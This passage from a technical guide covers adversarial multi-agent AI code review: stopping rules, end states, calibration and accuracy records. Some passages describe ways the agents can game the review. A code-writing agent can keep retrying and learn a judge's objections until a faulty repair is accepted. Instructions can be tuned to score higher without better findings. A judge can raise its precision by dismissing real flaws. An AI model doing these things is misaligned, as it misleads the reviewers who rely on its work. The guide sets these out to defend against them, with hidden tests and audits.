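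Stopping early sometimes lowered accuracy. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 91.3% at round 3 and 96.0% after 14 rounds. The agents also had equal roles and chose among answers, so the experiment supports a low cap on review rounds only indirectly. Evidence from reviews favours an even lower cap, since VulTrial's score fell with each added round and Song found one round of review was best.

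More elaborate stopping rules have not clearly done better than a fixed limit. When Wang and colleagues stopped each debate once the majority answer was stable, average accuracy was 76.1%, slightly lower than with the fixed limit, and token use was slightly higher. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) uses a similar rule, which ends a debate if the judge's preferred answer is the same after two rounds. The paper's claim that this stability indicates correct reasoning is only a hypothesis, and a judge with a consistent bias would be just as stable.

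Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a statistical rule. After each round, a judge scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The rule adds up the evidence in these scores:

Λ = sum over rounds of log(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

Here, s is the round's score, f₁(s) is how likely that score is when the agents have converged on a right answer, and f₀(s) is how likely it is when they have not. Morandi estimated both from 40 separate questions for each type of task. With a target error rate of 5%, the debate ends in "consensus" when Λ reaches 2.94 and in "no consensus" when it falls to −2.94. After eight rounds without either result, the debate ends as "capped".

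On school mathematics problems, the rule stopped after 1.01 rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it reached the eight-round cap 99.5% of the time. The judge's agreement scores on those questions averaged 0.95 when the group was wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so they were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A plain vote among three answers was at least as accurate as the rule on both sets. The vote took three model calls per question, while the rule took about four on the mathematics problems and about 32 on the multiple-choice questions.

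Morandi also simulated a rule that stops the debate when the agreement score barely changes between rounds. The rule classified debates no better than chance, but the simulation drew each round's score independently, so a stable score could not have meant anything. Scores in a real debate might behave differently.

Accuracy also depends on how the system chooses an answer after the debate stops. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained one model both to end a debate and to choose the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full system got 72.0% of one set of reasoning questions right. Accuracy was 66.2% when the model only ended the debate and a majority vote chose the answer, and 62.0% when the model only chose the answer after a fixed three rounds.

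None of these experiments tested thresholds for repeated findings, malformed files or spending in a code review. A team can reasonably start with one exchange of arguments and at most two or three repair attempts, then check its own logs to see whether later rounds ever change a correct outcome.

### How a run can end

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, argues that a loop should finish in a named state, and that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success. Macedo's five states could apply to a review as follows:

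| State | Meaning in a review | Can the work count as approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The judge has ruled on every finding | Only if no serious finding is upheld or unresolved |
| No-op | There was nothing to review | No, the log records it as skipped |
| Blocked | A role lacks a file or permission, or keeps returning unusable output | No |
| Stalled | Rounds repeat without change while findings remain open | No |
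| Exhausted | The review has reached its cap or spending limit | No |

Macedo read 50 published loops, including Forward Future's, and found that 74% named their end states. Forward Future's instructions include the rule "Never report a stalled, errored, or exhausted run as approved."

Other programs must be able to read how the review ended, because an automated build may merge the code without anyone opening the report. latere-ai's program returns exit code 0 for a clean review and 1 for unresolved disputes, with separate exit codes for interruptions and for failures before the review starts. A build that accepts only 0 would block the merge in all the other cases.

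After stopping a review, the orchestrator should send every open finding to a person, along with both sides' arguments, the trigger that stopped the review and the evidence that would settle the dispute. The person can then rule on the finding, supply the missing file or accept the risk. Restarting with only a higher limit would probably produce more of the same argument.

If the review includes repairs, the orchestrator should also restore the last sound version, which may not be the latest one. For example, if the first repair of the pagination function passes all the tests and the second breaks them, the orchestrator should restore the first and keep the second in a separate branch for a person to inspect. Work can safely resume from the restored version, but that version still isn't approved.

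### Why repeated attempts are risky

A faulty repair has a better chance of approval if its author can keep trying. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of faulty repairs and its errors are independent. If an author submits three faulty repairs in turn, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

This happens even if the author learns nothing between attempts. But each rejection usually includes reasons, which tell the author what this judge objects to. If they raise the chance of wrongful acceptance to 30% on the second attempt and 40% on the third, the total becomes:

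1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 66%

Wahi stops PROCTOR after three attempts partly for this reason, but calls the cap "a mitigation, not a solution".

*Cross-Model Adversarial Review* recommends a new reviewer session after every failed attempt. This prevents the reviewer from merely checking whether the author fixed its last complaint. It offers less protection against an author that has learned to satisfy the judge, because a new session on the same model is likely to have the same preferences.

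Withholding some of the tests is a stronger safeguard. Wahi divides larger sets of evaluation cases in two and never shows the second part to the agents that diagnose, write or grade changes. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The similar gains suggest the changes were real improvements, although 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. In a code review, the orchestrator could run hidden tests on each repair the judge accepts and send any failure to a person instead of back to the author, because a hidden test is no longer useful once the author has seen it.

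## How is accuracy tracked and used for calibration?

If a team saves its verdicts and later records whether each flaw turned out to be real, it can measure how often each role is right. It can also measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of being right. If a prosecutor is well calibrated, about 80% of the findings it rates at 80% confidence are real.

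### The record for each finding

The orchestrator can copy most of the record from the review's files and add the outcome later. For the pagination function, the entries might be:

| Finding | Prosecutor's confidence | Defender's answer | Verdict | Outcome | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item too many | 0.95 | Conceded | Upheld | Real | A test that fails on the frozen code and passes after the repair |
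| Crash on an empty list | 0.60 | Refuted | Dismissed | Not real | A test run on the frozen code |
| Negative page numbers | 0.50 | Could not settle it | Unresolved | Unknown | None until the library's maintainer rules |

Each entry should also record the code version and each role's model and instruction version, because a change in any of these can change the accuracy.

An executed check is the strongest evidence, if it tests the alleged flaw. A merged fix is weaker, since it shows only that someone thought the code worth changing. Signs of activity on a review platform are weaker still. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should reject every quantity below one but accepts −3. A programmer reformats the line, so the platform marks the reviewer's comment as outdated, although the flaw remains. The next version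 rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The version after that is correct, but a later change to a helper function lets zero through again. If the team had recorded "fixed" when the comment became outdated, the record would have been right for only one of these four versions.

In a test on artificial histories of small Python programs, Alenezi found that this shortcut marked the flaw as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. The rate in real projects could be quite different. Alenezi proposes tying each outcome to a version and a test, and rerunning the test whenever code it depends on changes. Alenezi also separates "fixed" from two other labels: "invalid" for a comment that was wrong from the start, and "obsolete" for one that a change in requirements made irrelevant. Only an invalid finding should count against the prosecutor.

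Human rulings also need careful interpretation. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit, a widely used review tool, had left on code in 239 projects. Developers replied to 31,073 of them, or about 9%. They accepted 36.4% of the comments they answered, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3%. Some of the rejected comments were redundant, outside the scope of the change or contrary to the project's habits, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the finding was false. The comments without replies have no recorded outcome, though developers may have acted on some of them.

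### A measure for each role

One overall score would hide which role made the mistakes. These measures separate them:

| Role | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Precision of its list | Real findings / all findings raised |
| Defender | Accuracy of refutations | Refuted findings that prove false / all refuted findings |
| Defender | Accuracy of concessions | Conceded findings that prove real / all conceded findings |
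| Judge | Precision | Real findings upheld / all findings upheld |
| Judge | Recall among the findings raised | Real findings upheld / all real findings raised |
| Judge | Share decided | Findings upheld or dismissed / all findings |

The defender needs two measures because a defender that concedes everything never makes a wrong refutation.

Suppose a judge has ruled on 100 findings. It upheld 60, of which 45 proved real, and dismissed 40. The team doesn't know how many of the dismissed findings were real, so it audits a random sample of 20. It finds three real flaws, which gives an estimate of six among all 40.

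| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Dismissed (estimated) | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The judge's precision is 45/60, or 75%, compared with about 51% for the prosecutor, so the judge improved the list considerably. The judge's recall among the findings raised is about 45/51, or 88%, but the audit was small. A 95% interval for the number of real flaws among the 40 dismissals runs from 3 to 12, which puts recall between 79% and 94%. The table omits flaws that the prosecutor never raised. A team can estimate how many the prosecutor misses by planting known flaws, but only for flaws of the kind it plants.

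### Why dismissals need an audit

Teams have a reason to follow up findings the judge upheld, because someone has to fix the flaws, but they usually don't revisit dismissed findings. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, and the dismissal would have looked correct if a person had not intervened.

A judge can also improve its visible score by dismissing more findings. If the judge in the example had upheld only 30 findings, 27 of them real, its precision would have risen to 90%, but its recall among the findings raised would have fallen to 27/51, or 53%. Nobody would have noticed the drop without an audit. Kwon (2026) therefore argues in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that a team should audit the findings the system dropped before marking a review run as complete.

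The audit should sample dismissals at random and include findings the prosecutor withdrew. Mixing in some upheld findings and hiding all the verdicts helps the auditor judge each finding without being anchored by the earlier verdict.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a measure in 1950 that scores stated probabilities directly. Write p for the probability an agent gave that a finding is real, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the finding is real and 0 if it is not. Over N findings:

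Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between an agent's stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better and zero is perfect. In the pagination review, the prosecutor gave 0.95 to a finding that was real and 0.60 to one that was false. The squared gaps are 0.0025 and 0.36, which average to about 0.18. An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The finding about negative page numbers is left out of the calculation until it has an outcome.

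*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), which uses the score for code, points out that a good score is easier to get when nearly all outcomes are the same. If 90% of findings are real, an agent can score 0.09 by saying 90% every time. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the agent with such a constant guess:

Skill = 1 − (agent's Brier score / Brier score of the constant guess)

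A Brier score of 0.18 gives a skill score of about 0.28 when half the findings are real. When 90% are real, the same Brier score gives a skill score of −1, which is much worse than always predicting a 90% chance that a finding is real.

Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts findings into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Unlike the Brier score, it does not reward a prosecutor for giving correct findings higher confidence than incorrect ones. In the example with 100 findings, a prosecutor that gave every finding 51% would have no calibration error, yet its confidence would not help the judge tell any two findings apart. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports both measures for models that write code. When the models gave a confidence of 80% or more, their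 code was secure far less often than that.

### Asking for a probability without the penalties

Some instructions announce a points system, which can distort the confidence that reviewers put on record. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) gave four AI reviewers 720 patches, half of which had failed their tests. The reviewers stated the probability that each patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. In one version of the prompt, both kinds of error carried the same penalty. In the other, the penalty for accepting a bad patch was ten times the penalty for rejecting a good one, so a reviewer should reject any patch with at least a 1 in 11 chance of failing.

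The higher cost should change the decision but not the probability, because the patch is the same. But the stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction, and the Brier score worsened by 0.03. For three of the four reviewers, the shift in probabilities was clearly larger than the variation between repeated calls with the same prompt. When no warning accompanied the patch, Mistral's model gave the threshold printed in the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 cases. It never gave that number in the matching cases where the prompt didn't contain it.

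Kudum and colleagues then applied the tenfold penalty in code to the probabilities from the equal-penalty prompt. Losses fell for all four reviewers, but none did better than rejecting every patch. This is another reason to keep the points out of the prompt and have the orchestrator apply them. A team that changes its scoring scheme should also avoid pooling confidence figures from before and after the change.

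### How little a short record proves

If a judge is right on 9 of its first 10 verdicts, its accuracy looks like 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how uncertain that figure is. With an observed share s, n verdicts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a judge rules correctly in 9 out of 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%, so the judge could be excellent or only slightly better than a coin flip. With 90 correct rulings out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%.

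The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, and findings from one piece of code often are not. Kwon planted a defect in each of eight programs and ran several review methods three times on each. A two-pass method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and a one-pass method found it in 14. If the runs are treated as 24 separate trials, the difference looks significant (p = 0.017). But the three runs on a program tended to succeed or fail together, and when Kwon counted each program once, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0625). A team should likewise count the separate changes its record covers, because ten findings from one pull request may all depend on the same misunderstanding.

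### Using the record

The simplest use of an accuracy record is to adjust stated confidence. If only 24 of the 40 findings that a prosecutor rated at about 90% were real, the orchestrator can treat its next 90% rating as 60%. Moon found that a correction learned on one set of questions can fail on another, so the team should test the adjustment on later findings before relying on it.

The record can also help decide who reviews what. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews and merges some lower-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. Developers later reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate for other changes. A sound division by risk should produce this difference, but it isn't evidence that RADAR reviews better than a person, because people received the riskier changes.

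Teams can also use an agent's repeated mistakes to revise its instructions. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of surveyed developers reported adding human feedback to their AI reviewer's instructions or context.

When the prosecutor's instructions are revised to raise the judge's score, the prosecutor may produce wording that scores higher without better findings, as happened with the stock phrases in PROCTOR. Tuning the judge has a similar problem. One of Wahi's judges matched human scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but matched only about half of the reference scores on all 54. Revisions, like repairs, therefore need testing on cases not used for tuning.

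An accuracy record can also become outdated if the model changes. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, note that the model names they used carried no date, so the provider could update a model without changing its name. A team can check for changes by regularly giving the agents a few old findings with known outcomes, and start a new record if the results shift.

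### When another model supplies the truth

Checking outcomes by hand is slow, so teams often ask another model whether each finding was real and record its answers, including the wrong ones, as fact. A model that accepts 96% of real findings and 75% of false ones, about as lenient as most of the judges in Jain and colleagues' test, would label about 86 of the 100 findings in the example as real, when only 51 are.

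Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a sample that people have labelled. Let m be the share of all findings that the model calls real, q₁ the share of real findings it calls real, and q₀ the share of false findings it calls false. Then:

True share = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

With m = 0.857, q₁ = 0.96 and q₀ = 0.25, the formula gives 0.107 / 0.21, or 51%. But dividing by 0.21 magnifies every error, so if m is off by two percentage points, the result changes by almost ten. With a better checker (q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7), Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human labels to narrow a 95% interval to ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrections based on few labels can be unstable.

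People make scoring errors too. Kwon found that an earlier round of hand scoring had recorded six claims in four empty answers. Before using a rebuilt scorer, Kwon tested it on 12 fabricated claims and 12 real ones. It rejected all the fabricated claims and kept 11 of the real ones. Any team could easily copy this test, though 12 claims of each kind can reveal only large faults.

### Gossipcat's scoreboard

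A post from June 2026 describes *Gossipcat*, a review program that keeps a running score for every agent. The agents have no fixed roles. Each one reviews a change and then checks the others' findings, so it acts first as a prosecutor and then as something between a defender and a judge. Every finding must cite a file and line. If the line doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, the agent that cited it loses points. All the post's figures come from the developer's own measurements on their own projects.

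| Agent | Accuracy | Scored signals |
|---|---|---|
| sonnet-reviewer | 0.93 | 1,680 |
| gemini-reviewer | 0.93 | 585 |
| deepseek-challenger | 0.39 | 707 |
| sonnet-implementer | 0.00 | 14 |

An earlier version assigned work to any agent that scored above 0.8 in a category. The program now gives the scores to the model that chooses the agents and lets it decide. The developer never runs deepseek-challenger alone but keeps it for the findings that other agents miss. The scoreboard only partly supports this, since deepseek-challenger's uniqueness score is 0.39, compared with 0.50 for sonnet-reviewer.

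The program also edits an agent's prompt when at least three signals from at least two agents point to the same weakness. It writes a file describing the agent's typical mistakes and adds it to the prompt. The developer considers such a file proven only after about 80 further signals and a test based on the Wilson method. Nine files had passed at the time of the post, and in the most recent round none of 33 changed status. This is slow but sensible, given the problem of short records.

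According to the developer, a single reviewer presents an invented bug as critical 5% to 10% of the time, and *Gossipcat* reduces this to below 1%. The post gives no counts to support either figure. Its other counts don't agree well, since the text mentions about 19 recorded hallucinations while the scoreboard's entries add up to 75. The score also measures less than it appears to, because a finding with an accurate citation can still be false.

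### The deployment on more than 500 pull requests

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, an undated article by a team that maintains 22 connected services, describes the largest reported use of opposed roles in everyday work. Each service has a reviewer agent, which acts as the prosecutor, and a developer agent, which acts as the defender and also judges each finding valid, invalid or ambiguous. The team reports a false-alarm rate of about 7% over more than 500 pull requests, compared with 30% to 60% for a single reviewer on the same code.

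The 7% is the share of findings the defenders dismissed. It would be the true false-alarm rate only if the defenders were always right. A defender that wrongly conceded every false alarm would reduce the figure to zero. The article's detailed sample of nine pull requests, which lists 101 valid findings, 8 invalid and 3 ambiguous, has the same limitation, because its "precision" of 90.2% is the share the defenders accepted.

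People audit about 10% of the dismissals each week. This can reveal real flaws that the defenders rejected but not false alarms that they accepted, and those false alarms would push the true rate above 7%. In the nine-request sample, 10% of the dismissals is less than one finding. The team acknowledges that the rate is self-reported and that people should audit both kinds of verdict at random.

Some dismissals are convincing. In one case, a prosecutor reported that a component was unused, and the defender found two places that used it, both outside the changed files. The team limits how the record can change the agents. The same false alarm must occur in at least three pull requests before the system proposes new instructions, and a senior developer must approve them. The team can also protect rules, such as authorization checks, from removal. It monitors each defender's dismissal rate in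 case one starts rejecting real flaws.

### Findings that match no known flaw

Many evaluations compare findings with a list of known flaws instead of asking a judge. The list is never complete, so a finding that isn't on it may still be real. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how large this effect can be. They collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025, then had ten models search the versions from that date for bugs.

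No model's precision exceeded 8.1% when the researchers counted only matches with those fixes. That count treats every unmatched finding as a false alarm, but a panel of other models examined samples of the findings, tried to trigger each bug with realistic input, and confirmed 84% of the unmatched ones. The researchers also graded 180 findings themselves without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 that neither side had called inconclusive.

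Even a perfect bug finder would have low precision when scored against this list. Paina and colleagues estimate that the maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in the old versions, depending on the statistical model and whether the period is five years or ten. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of 26% to 47%, because only 2,457 of them have been fixed so far.

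However, a bug can be real without anyone wanting to fix it. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs the agents found would remain unfixed after ten years. A team should therefore decide whether its record measures "real" or "worth fixing", and keep the two outcomes in separate fields.

The list of known bugs also contained errors. A person and a model each checked the same 100 entries. The person rejected 12 and the model rejected 17, but they both rejected only 6 of the same entries, so the model did not reliably identify which entries were wrong.

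Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found a similar gap at Airbnb, where they built a list from security problems reported by outside researchers, hired testers and company engineers. In one test, the known flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it but reported eight findings about missing permission checks in five related parts, all of which could be real. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri therefore measure only recall and do not count unmatched findings as false. Their recall estimates are also uncertain because the tests covered only 40 and 49 flaws and GPT-5.5 judged every model's findings, including its own.

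A team that keeps its own record should mark a finding "unknown" until it has an outcome, and should report precision as a range. Suppose 45 of 60 upheld findings have proved real, 6 have proved false and 9 are still unknown. Precision is between 75% (45/60), if all 9 prove false, and 90% (54/60), if all 9 prove real.

Matching can also give too much credit. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A program that compared only file names would have counted these as successes. The record should mark a finding as real only if it identifies the cause of the known flaw. This can be checked by repairing that cause and seeing whether the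 failure the prosecutor described goes away.
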